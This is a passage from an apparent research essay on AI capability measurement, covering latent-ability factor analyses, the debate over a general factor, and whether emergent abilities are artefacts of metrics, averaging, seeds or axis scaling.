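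Epoch AI uses this component to ask why the first one is so large. There may be a single underlying ability, so that whatever improves it improves performance on every task. Or there may be many unrelated abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all. Both explanations would produce much the same table of scores, but they lead to different forecasts for an unusual task that no developer has worked on. Models should improve at that task if there is a single ability, but might not if there are many. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for many abilities, since Anthropic's work on agents and coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

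### Predicting hard questions from easy ones

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, use ability to forecast performance on single questions. They found that a model's ability θ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

θ = a·log(C) + b

The predicted score on a benchmark is then the average of the item response formula given earlier over the benchmark's questions. In this model, every question in a benchmark depends on the same ability and differs from the others only in difficulty and sharpness, whereas Xu and colleagues at ByteDance sorted questions into clusters and gave each cluster its own curve.

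Truong and colleagues used 6,612 checkpoints of models with between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 mixtures of text. They used five of the mixtures to estimate the properties of 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. For the other 20 mixtures, they estimated each model's ability from only 50 questions per benchmark. They used the smaller models to predict which mixtures would give the best scores at a billion parameters. Their method matched the best existing one on three benchmarks and beat it on four. They found no useful trend on the other three, apparently because the questions in those benchmarks are too alike to distinguish between models.

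A second experiment bears more directly on emergence. Truong and colleagues divided each benchmark into easy and hard questions, then used ability estimated from the easy ones alone to predict how scores on the hard ones would grow with scale. The predictions were close to the actual scores. Ability on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, also predicted scores on the harder ARC Challenge. If this holds widely, a model's progress on tasks it can already do helps predict its performance on tasks it can't do yet.

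However, the difficulty estimates for the hard questions came from other models' answers to them. The method can predict when the next model will reach a level of difficulty only after someone has measured that level, which limits it to established benchmarks. The transfer was also between sets of questions that test much the same thing, so it is stronger evidence for an ability at science questions than for one ability behind everything.

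### Why studies find different numbers of abilities

If latent abilities are the units, we should be able to count them, but published counts run from one to eight. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. This factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and the paper suggests that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used a more varied set of 27 tasks and found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. The language modelling factor appeared because four of the tasks measured how well a model predicts or judges ordinary text. Models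 with extra training in following instructions tended to be worse at these tasks and better at reasoning, which helped to separate the two factors. But the study included only 29 models, and the fit was poor by the usual standards.

The choice matters even more when models that do well on some tests do badly on others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and also finds three factors, with a single factor explaining only 47 per cent. Scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests correlate at 0.89, but both correlate at about −0.7 with scores on a test that penalises refusing harmless requests. Making a model more cautious raises its scores on some of these tests and lowers them on others.

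The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. As Epoch AI notes, models from very different years will rank in the same order on almost any test, so a wide range of release dates produces high correlations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks and found that one component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance. On four of those benchmarks, the first component's share was 92 per cent among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among the next seven, and 64 per cent among four models from late 2024 and 2025. That could mean general ability is splitting into separate abilities as developers train models specifically to reason, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this. Four models also allow at most three components, so the first must account for at least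 a third of the variance regardless of the scores.

Researchers also use different rules for when to stop adding factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including comprehension of long documents, ethical judgement and graduate-level reasoning, but they do not claim that eight is the only correct number for their data. They kept factors that each explained more variance than an average task, and aimed to cover 85 per cent of the variance in total. The single factor that explained 75 per cent would also have fallen short of that target. A stricter rule keeps only factors larger than those in random data. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) applies this rule to a dataset in which the first factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variance, and up to three factors pass.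 Its forecasts were sometimes better with two factors, or with more than three.

Structures can also be compared by how well they predict answers that were not used to fit them. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. The best had seven factors, a general one plus a separate one for each benchmark. It ranked a right answer above a wrong one 95 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for a general factor alone. But six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also reached 95 per cent, with only a slightly larger average error. A model's other answers on the same benchmark therefore seem to provide nearly all the information needed to predict the next one. The general factor is useful mainly for predicting answers on one benchmark from answers on another,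 which unrelated factors cannot do.

Many entries in the large leaderboard samples are modified copies of a few original models, so 4,000 rows contain far fewer than 4,000 independent cases.

Researchers who agree on the number of factors may still disagree about what the factors are. In ordinary factor analysis they can rotate the axes, replacing "reasoning" and "comprehension" with two mixtures of them, and the equation fits exactly as well. They choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret and then name the factors after the tests that load on them. Categories chosen beforehand may not predict much better. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open models 13 tasks adapted from psychology experiments and found two dimensions, the second of them unstable. Grouping the tasks under headings such as working memory and social reasoning reduced the error in predicting new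 model families by only 3 per cent, which could be chance, since about 15 per cent of random groupings did at least as well.

### Is the leading factor just model size?

Kearns objects that the leading factor may be little more than a measure of scale. A language model's parameter count predicts its test results, so factor analysis, which extracts the largest source of variation across tests, may simply recover parameter count. Psychologists had no reason to allow for this when they developed the method, since people have no comparable measure of size that predicts their exam results.

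To test this, Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 parts of BBH, a selection of hard BIG-bench tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the five factors explained. Parameter count accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor, almost as much as it did on any single task.

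Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, puts size into the equation:

x′ = L·(w·log(n) + u) + e

Here n is the parameter count, w sets how much each ability depends on it, and u is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. The scores x′ are transformed so that an S-shaped rise becomes a straight line. With this model, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the explained variance. The first rises earliest with size and covers tasks such as counting objects. The second covers sarcasm and judgements about causes. The third covers keeping track of changes over several steps and appears mostly in the largest models. If these factors are real, they are a more useful guide to emergence than a single general ability, because they appear in a particular order as models grow.

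But the results do not clearly support the objection. Kearns also tried the transformation without adding size and got almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. So the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because of the transformation. The new factors also depend on size about as much as the old one did, with parameter count accounting for 38 to 55 per cent of their variation.

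Controlling for model size weakens the correlations between task scores but doesn't eliminate them. In Kearns's data, it reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Hou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between their first component and the logarithm of size, but the component still explained 27 per cent of the variance after they controlled for size, down from 39 per cent. Some of what remains may still reflect scale, because parameter count doesn't include how much text a model was trained on.

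To compare forecasts, Kearns then held out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, fitted the link to the held-out task on the lowest 80 per cent of its scores, and predicted the highest 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components in the style of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for parameter count. The structured model was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its advantage was not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of it came from a single task. The clearest result is that both sets of abilities predicted scores much better than parameter count did. So the leading factor partly reflects size, but a model's position also contains information that its parameter count does not.

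### Many skills can look like one ability

Even if a general factor remains after fully accounting for model size, it might not correspond to any one thing inside the model. Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of general intelligence, or g, in psychology. It can mean a statistical summary of the fact that test scores rise together, or a single capacity that causes them to do so. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made the classic argument that the first can exist without the second.

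Imagine 1,000 independent skills, so that having one says nothing about having another. Each test draws on 600 of them at random, and a person's score is the total of their levels on those 600. Two tests will share about 360 skills, because 60 per cent of the skills in the first test will also be in the second. The correlation between the two scores is the shared variance divided by the total variance of one test, which is 360/600, or 0.6. In general, if each test draws on a fraction f of N skills,

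correlation = f²N / (fN) = f

This calculation includes no general ability. But if ten such tests all correlate with one another at 0.6, their first principal component accounts for 0.6 + 0.4/10, or 64 per cent, of the variance. Krakauer gives a typical figure of 40 to 60 per cent for human intelligence tests.

Defenders of g reply that independently designed test batteries give almost the same general factor, with correlations above 0.95. But random sampling would produce something similar. With f at 0.6, the average of ten tests would correlate at 0.94 with the average of ten others, because the tests in each set would together draw on nearly all the skills. Defenders also point out that g predicts education and performance at work, but this doesn't settle the matter either, since a job presumably draws on many skills too.

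Thomson's argument needs some adjustment for language models. Sampling alone would produce Epoch's typical correlation of 0.73 only if each benchmark drew on almost three-quarters of all the skills involved. That is hard to believe of a coding test and a general knowledge test, particularly if skills are as small and numerous as Michaud and colleagues suppose quanta are.

In Michaud and colleagues' theory, however, networks learn quanta in roughly the same order, starting with the most useful, so quanta would not be independent across models. Suppose that one test has three questions, which require the 10th, 1,000th and 100,000th quanta, and another has three that require the 20th, 2,000th and 200,000th. The tests share no quanta. A model that has learned the first 50 quanta gets one question right on each test, a model with 5,000 gets two, and a model with a million gets all three. These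 models' scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, so one component explains all the variance. A model's position on that component reflects how many quanta it has learned, so we would expect it to track scale, as the leading factor partly does.

A table of scores with one large dimension could therefore come from a single general ability or from a million separate quanta. It could also come from skills that support each other's growth, as in mutualism, a theory of human intelligence that Krakauer mentions. Minniti and colleagues' networks behave somewhat similarly, because learning one quantum can make another easier to learn.

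The explanation matters to a forecaster when developers change the mixture of training text. If models learn separate skills, a new mixture could change the order in which they learn them, as it did in Minniti and colleagues' networks. A model might then reach the same position on the scale as earlier models without having all the skills they had there.

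## Whether the choice of unit makes emergence look sudden

The same models can produce a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on what a researcher plots. In Minniti and colleagues' parity experiment, for example, the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop on the median task. Simple arithmetic explains much of the disagreement about whether capabilities emerge suddenly. Averaging over many items or over training runs can smooth out jumps, while requiring several correct tokens at once can make steady progress look like a jump. Stretching an axis can have either effect.

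### Averaging over items

Suppose a benchmark has ten items, each of which a model either always solves or always fails. Models start to solve the first item at 1 billion parameters, the second at 2 billion, the third at 4 billion, and so on up to 512 billion. The benchmark score then rises by ten points with every doubling of size, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. If eight of the steps fell between 32 and 64 billion parameters instead, the score would jump by 80 points there. The shape of the average therefore depends on how the steps are spread out. It is a poor guide to whether each item improves suddenly, because ten items that all improved slowly over the whole range would give much the same straight line.

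Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss during a training run into parts to see what its smooth average hides. They first tracked the loss on each example separately and grouped examples whose losses fell at the same times. This works badly for examples that need several skills, such as the polygenic tokens of Michaud and colleagues, because the loss curve of each such example is itself a sum of several drops. So they also divided each example's loss by direction.

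Training moves a network through a space with one dimension for every parameter. We can divide any movement in this space into parts along chosen directions, just as we can divide a walk north-east into a part north and a part east. For an example x and a direction b, the change in loss between two checkpoints is roughly

change in loss on x due to b ≈ (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b)

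with a small correction for curvature. Adding up these changes gives a separate loss curve for every pairing of an example with a direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues call the method POLCA. They use the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply at successive checkpoints, and drop any along which the average loss did not fall over the whole of training. A clustering algorithm then groups examples with similar curves, one direction at a time, so an example can belong to several groups.

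Kangaslahti and colleagues tried POLCA on a network learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves sorted them by which digit of the answer the network had to predict. POLCA found these groups and also the skill of carrying, which the first method had missed. The researchers also report interpretable groups in English text.

This is good evidence that a smooth loss can conceal the learning of a recognisable skill, but weaker evidence that the learning was abrupt. They date a breakthrough to the moment when change accelerates most, and call it hidden if, on average across the group, that moment comes after the ordinary loss has levelled off. But even a curve that changes gradually throughout has a moment of greatest acceleration. The curves also depend on which directions are chosen, and POLCA works with any set. Splitting an average into its components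 doesn't always reveal sudden changes, either. The circuit Nanda and colleagues studied grew gradually while the test loss stayed flat.

### Requiring every token to be right

If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, an answer of k tokens passes exact match with probability p^k:

| Chance of each token being right | Score with 1 token | Score with 5 tokens | Score with 10 tokens |
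|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

When answers are ten tokens long, the model appears to fail completely at the top of the table and gets most answers right at the bottom. The last increase in p, from 0.90 to 0.95, raises accuracy by 25 percentage points.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that effects of this kind explain most reports of emergence. They combine p^k with the power law for loss. If the loss per token is (N/c)^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants, then

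accuracy ≈ p^k = e^(−k·(N/c)^(−α))

For accuracy to stay the same as answer length k grows, model size N has to grow in proportion to k^(1/α). With α = 0.25, answers twice as long need a model 16 times as large. The ability to do long sums could therefore emerge at a much larger scale than the ability to do short ones, even if the larger models had no new skill.

To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same GPT-3 outputs in two ways. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, and the models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger. Token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct an answer, is about k(1 − p), and it improved steadily with model size.

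They also made the tests larger. A model with a true accuracy of 0.6 per cent gets every question wrong on a 100-question test more than half the time, so a small test can make a weak ability look absent. With more questions, every model scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^k predicts.

On BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the hand-labelled emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. The figure would mean more if we knew what share of all BIG-bench results use those metrics, since a very common metric would account for many cases even if it did not make emergence more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues do note that BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and that most metrics showed no emergence. They also produced sudden emergence in image networks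 just by changing the metric, and they knew of no earlier reports of emergence in such networks.

These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump, but they don't rule out real jumps. The GPT-3 comparison has only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two, so it could miss much of what happens between the sizes tested. Wei and colleagues had already scored three emergent tasks with every metric BIG-bench provided, including several that give partial credit, and performance jumped under all of them. Partial-credit metrics aren't necessarily proportional to the number of correct tokens, so these results don't settle whether the jumps were real. But Jason Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* points out that even the loss has a large kink on a task of transliterating words from the phonetic alphabet.

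Changing the metric here also changes the unit. Exact match scores the whole sum as one success or failure, while edit distance gives credit for each correct digit. Jason Wei defends the larger unit with the example of 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he sees little use in giving it partial credit, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. The essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares emergence to training for a one-metre hurdle. The height an athlete can jump increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The essay concludes that some emergence is real because many useful tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get several things right. For example, a chain of ten deductions may be worthless if one is wrong.

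### Averaging over runs that succeed or fail

Suppose that every training run either succeeds and scores 90 per cent, or fails and scores 5 per cent. Over five model sizes, the share of runs that succeed rises from 10 to 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The mean score then rises in equal steps from 13.5 to 81.5 per cent, although every individual run scores either 5 or 90. A developer who trains only one model at each size will probably see a sudden jump, and the size at which it appears will depend partly on chance.

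Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in small Transformers trained to add. They trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. They increased either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and trained models from 200 random seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs formed one group that could handle the longer sums and another that largely failed. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high at one point, while the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy also changed gradually at that point.

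The one real threshold came well before that leap. Single-layer networks, however wide, never managed the longer sums, even though they were perfect on sums of the lengths they were trained on. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers or, in the experiments on width, two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues regard this as the minimum capacity for the task. A forecaster with one run per size could easily mistake the later point, where most runs succeed, for the smallest size at which success is possible.

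Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The runs still fell into two groups, so the split was not just a product of exact match.

Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started with the finished Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the text, most runs scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, some runs stayed near zero and the rest scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, every run scored at about that level or better. With a 1.5-billion-parameter version, every run did so when MMLU made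 up only 10 per cent of the text.

The groups differed mainly in whether the model gave a valid option at all, and only some runs in the better group had recovered any of the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test. The runs also formed separate groups when the researchers measured loss, and in some cases the groups were visible in loss but not in accuracy. We would expect the opposite if continuous metrics always removed jumps. These runs all started from the same trained network, so they probably show only part of the variation between models trained from scratch. Baherwani and colleagues used ten fully independent runs at each size and describe similar randomness in when a capability appears during training.

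Averaging over runs doesn't always give a smooth curve. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. They varied the share of the other sentences that pointed to the correct rule. When that share reached 10 per cent, mean accuracy on sentences where the two rules disagree jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent, although some runs still followed the wrong rule. The mean is smooth only if the chance of success changes gradually, and here it jumped. The mean can even fall without successful runs getting worse. On a counting task, it dropped over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded.

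### Right and wrong options in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice questions have short answers, so the compounding of per-token errors (p^k) can't explain a jump in their scores. Wei and colleagues looked at three such BIG-bench tasks on which Google's LaMDA models show emergence. While accuracy was still near chance, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options both rose with scale. At a certain model size they diverged, and accuracy rose substantially.

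The average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options can both rise, even though the options' probabilities add up to one. Wei and colleagues explain that this happens because larger models give less extreme probabilities. Suppose a model picks one of two options at random and gives it a probability of 0.99, leaving 0.01 for the other. Its average log-probability is (ln 0.99 + ln 0.01)/2, or about −2.3, for both the right and the wrong option. A model that gives each option 0.5 has an average of −0.69 for both. Its loss is 1.6 nats lower because it isn't overconfident, but it is no better at identifying the right answer.

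This weakens one argument against sudden emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between one and the probability the model gives the right option. In the example above, the average Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25 while accuracy stays at 50 per cent. The Brier score may therefore improve smoothly because the model first becomes less confident and only later learns to pick the right option.

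Probabilities can also rise together when they are measured against every possible continuation instead of just the listed options. A small model might give each of four cities a probability of 0.001 as the next words after a question about a capital. A larger model that has learned the answer should be a city might give each of them 0.1. The loss on the right answer falls from 6.9 to 2.3, but the model still gives the right city the same probability as the other three.

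*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a follow-up by Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and six others, argues that the wrong answer options make performance harder to forecast. It covers five model families and twelve benchmarks, and measures how closely scores on each question follow training compute. On about 90 per cent of ARC Challenge questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one reduced that share to about 40 per cent. Converting the probabilities to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The Brier score did not restore it, so using a continuous metric was not enough to make performance predictable.

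The probability of the wrong options usually rises with that of the right one, but for a given probability on the right option, the total on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out this variation, because the score on each question depends on whether any single wrong option is more probable than the right one. The follow-up suggests fitting a separate curve to every wrong option on every question, but leaves open whether such curves would extrapolate well.

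Michaud instead takes the evidence as a sign that the network has learned a new mechanism. On this reading, small models improve their loss by learning which answers are plausible, or how confident to be. The probabilities of the right and wrong options diverge when the network learns something that distinguishes them. This explains why the early improvement in loss doesn't help accuracy, and why the gap opens at a particular model size. The forecasting account doesn't explain when the gap opens, but it does explain why accuracy is hard to extrapolate even when the probability of the right answer closely tracks compute.

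Wei and colleagues' graphs aren't enough to tell which of these readings is correct, because they show averages for a few model sizes, and one of the three tasks has only 32 questions. A gap that seems to open late could also come from opposite trends that cancel out, like those Wu and Lo found on easy and hard questions in MMLU.

A better test would track the margin on each question (the log-probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong one) at closely spaced checkpoints in several runs. If the problem is only one of forecasting, the margins should drift upwards from early on and cross zero at scattered times, and a curve fitted before a crossing should roughly predict when it will happen. If the model develops a new mechanism, the margins on a group of questions should show no upward trend at first, then rise together. In that case, copying attention patterns from a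 later checkpoint into an earlier one, as Baherwani and colleagues did for other tasks, should raise the margins on that group and affect other questions less.

Researchers would also have to check what the mechanism does. Zhao and colleagues point out that MMLU requires both knowledge and the ability to answer in the right format, and that earlier work attributes the jumps to the format. If a model already prefers the right answer when completing a sentence, but not when choosing a letter from A to D, the later jump would show that it had learned to use the letters. That would count as gaining the capability only if the unit is the test rather than the knowledge.

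### Stretching the axes

The steepness of a curve also depends on its axes. The figures for three-digit addition that Krakauer and colleagues cite are 1 per cent correct at 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure how steep each step is:

| How steepness is measured | From 6 to 13 billion | From 13 to 175 billion |
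|---|---|---|
| Percentage points per extra billion parameters | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters | 21 | 64 |
| Power of model size at which the score grows | 2.7 | 0.9 |

The first row corresponds to a graph with two linear axes, the second to one with a logarithmic horizontal axis, and the third to one with two logarithmic axes. The step to 175 billion parameters looks like the sudden one only on the second graph. Most published graphs of emergence use the second format, which may be why Krakauer and colleagues saw the jump at 175 billion, while Wei and colleagues put the emergence point at 13 billion.

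Jason Wei answered the complaint that emergence is an artefact of logarithmic axes by redrawing one of the original arithmetic graphs with a linear horizontal axis. The rise between about 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there because, as the table shows, a linear axis squeezes the smaller models together and makes the early step steeper. He also thinks a logarithmic axis is the natural choice because developers increase model size by multiples. The three versions of PaLM, for example, have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

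Another complaint is that the jumps would disappear if researchers trained enough models of intermediate sizes, since adding a single parameter is unlikely to take accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent. Jason Wei accepts this in theory, but answers that performance would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that nobody could predict the rise by extending the flat part. This is a claim about predictability, which depends on whether the position of the rise can be known in advance and not just on how steep it is. A curve that looks smooth in hindsight need not have been predictable, because someone who has seen all the results can find an axis that turns any score that keeps rising into a straight line.

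### Scales without equal steps

Ability has no natural unit, so trying to measure it directly does not avoid arbitrary axes. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, contrasts benchmark scores with temperature. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, meaning that one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Benchmark scores lack this property, since going from 50 to 51 per cent may take a small improvement in ability and going from 98 to 99 per cent a huge one, or the reverse.

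Latent abilities seem more promising, because Ho and colleagues place all models on one scale on which the best have improved by a steady 0.55 a year. But the scale gets its equal steps from the assumed S-shaped link between ability and score, and we can rewrite that link without changing any prediction. In their formula, a score depends only on α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its steepness. Now define a new capability H = e^C and a new difficulty G = e^D. The formula becomes

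score = 1 / (1 + (G/H)^α)

which gives exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no set of scores can show whether C or H is the true measure of ability. The two give quite different pictures of progress. On the first scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and a model one year further along the trend would be at 3.20. That year's improvement is about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the second scale, the three models are at about 5.0, 14.2 and 24.5, and the same year's improvement is larger than the whole gap.

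The essay makes a similar point about two well-known graphs of progress. Epoch's index rises in roughly a straight line, while the length of the tasks that models can complete grows exponentially. The essay treats these as essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Each extra hour adds the same amount to a task's length, but it is hard to say whether moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks takes as much ability as moving from 100-hour to 101-hour tasks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticises people who look for speed-ups and turning points in graphs of benchmark scores. A turning point on one scale may not appear on another that fits the data equally well.

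Changing the scale leaves some facts unchanged, as long as the new scale keeps the models in the same order. If one model is more capable than another on C, it is also more capable on H. Yes-or-no facts also stay the same, such as whether a model solved a particular problem or gave the right option a higher probability than each wrong one. Stretching the horizontal axis doesn't change the order of events in a training run either. If a previous-token head forms before induction, it comes first whether the axis shows steps or their logarithm.

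Two peaks in the distribution of scores across seeds are weaker evidence of two distinct groups of runs than they seem, because the choice of unit can create them. If the log-odds of a correct answer vary between seeds along a single bell curve, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, then converting them to percentages puts about two-thirds of the runs below 10 per cent or above 90, and the histogram has two peaks. Zhao and colleagues' check with a second metric makes this less likely to be the whole explanation of their results, but it covers only one of many possible rescalings. A completely empty gap, such as no run scoring between 20 and 70 per cent, would be stronger evidence of two groups, because rescaling can make the gap look narrower but can't put a run inside it.

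A claim of suddenness can still be definite if it specifies where the change starts and ends. "Five-digit addition will go from under 10 per cent correct to over 80 per cent within one doubling of compute" is true or false however anyone draws the graph. People will still have reasons to choose different intervals. A regulator who needs six months to respond might reasonably call any change that takes less than six months sudden, while a developer who plans the next model by compute may care more about how many doublings the change takes.

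## How to tell one capability from several

"Five-digit addition" could name one capability or several. Researchers have at least five ways to decide. A group of items might count as a single capability if:

- they appear together in training;
- scores on them rise and fall together across models;
- the model uses the same mechanism for all of them;
- training on some of them improves the rest;
- removing the ability to do one removes the others.

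These tests can give different answers. Imagine asking a network four questions: 23 + 34, the same sum written in words, 57 − 34, and the capital of Peru. One circuit in the network adds and another subtracts. Both can receive numbers from a component that reads digits. Another component reads number words for the adding circuit, and it develops later because those words are rarer in the training text. The network stores capitals elsewhere, and happens to learn Peru's at about the time it learns to calculate. The tests might then group the questions like this:

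| Test | Questions that go with 23 + 34 |
|---|---|
| Appears at the same time in training | 57 − 34; the capital of Peru |
| Rises and falls with it across models | all three, since larger models do better at everything |
| Uses the same circuit to get the answer | the sum in words |
| Improves with practice on sums in digits | the sum in words; 57 − 34 |
| Disappears when the digit reader is switched off | 57 − 34 |

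The last row depends on which part the researcher removes. Switching off the adding circuit would take away both sums and leave the subtraction.

Grouping tasks by shared parts also has a logical problem. To count capabilities, we need groups that don't overlap, so if A belongs with B and B belongs with C, then A must belong with C. But the sum in words shares the adding circuit with the sum in digits, and the sum in digits shares the digit reader with the subtraction, while the sum in words and the subtraction have no part in common.

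Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns applies two of their criteria to language models. Tests of one capability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other capabilities (discriminant validity). The second criterion is harder to meet because most benchmark scores correlate. If maths tests correlate no better with each other than with history tests, we have little reason to treat mathematical reasoning as a separate capability, even if the model solves maths problems.

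Psychologists also disagree about what makes a test valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes an account on which researchers first state how a capability should relate to others, such as how reasoning should relate to memory, and then check whether the scores fit. The psychologist Samuel Messick instead held that validity concerns the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to a particular use. His account seems to allow a regulator and an engineer to divide the same results into different capabilities. The choice of validity test also matters in practice, since *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that structural and predictive tests give conflicting results for economic benchmarks.

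### A shared order of learning

A model could learn two tasks at the same time by coincidence, but coincidence is less likely if many models do the same. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, published in April 2026, Emmy Liu and colleagues propose that language models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the complex ones built from them. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis.

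They tested it with 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, putting a letter in capitals, forming a plural, translating a word and naming a country's capital. They also chained simple operations into 38 composite tasks. In one, the model is given "run" and has to produce "RUNNING". In another, it is given "hola" and has to produce "olleh", which is "hello" backwards.

The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and came from four families. Liu and colleagues found each task's emergence point using about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. They mention nine models in the text, but their table of correlations has ten, which makes 45 pairs.

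With an accuracy threshold of 80 per cent, the rank correlation between the orders in which two models acquired the tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came early in every model, followed by changes of case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. Harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came last. The correlation was 0.87 even between Amber, whose training data emphasised ordinary language, and Crystal, whose training data emphasised computer code.

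Composites usually emerged no earlier than the tasks they were built from, as happened in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its parts, which the study calls a weak inversion, and in 3 it emerged before both, a strong inversion. The study doesn't explain how 38 composites produce 76 cases.

All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter. The example for the simple version of that task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the simple task may not be a component of the composites.

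Scoring alone would also tend to produce the expected order, with composite tasks emerging after their components, even if combining the steps required nothing new. If errors are independent, a model that scores 85 per cent on each of two simple tasks scores only about 72 per cent on their combination. Exact match makes long answers look harder for the same reason.

The agreement between models depends heavily on how one defines emergence. Liu and colleagues compared four definitions on 36 pairs of models:

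| A task emerges when the model reaches | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent accuracy | 0.86 |
| 80 per cent accuracy for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 |
| 50 per cent of its own best score on the task | 0.53 |
| 80 per cent of its own best score on the task | 0.50 |

With the relative thresholds in the last two rows, the correlation for some pairs was below 0.1. Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose best score is 10 per cent reaches half of its best at 5 per cent. They think that a model passes a fixed threshold above chance when the necessary computation starts to work, perhaps because a circuit has formed, and that this happens in the same order across models.

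That may be right, but fixed thresholds could also exaggerate the agreement, because Liu and colleagues rank all the tasks a model never learns as tied for last. Suppose two models learn the same 50 tasks out of 100, in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would be about 0.86, because the same 50 unlearned tasks tie for last in both. A relative threshold can assign even a badly learned task its own date, which removes much of this agreement. The study included tasks that models rarely learned, such as chains that reverse a word, on which scores were usually zero throughout training. A correlation among only the tasks that both models learned would be better evidence of a shared order.

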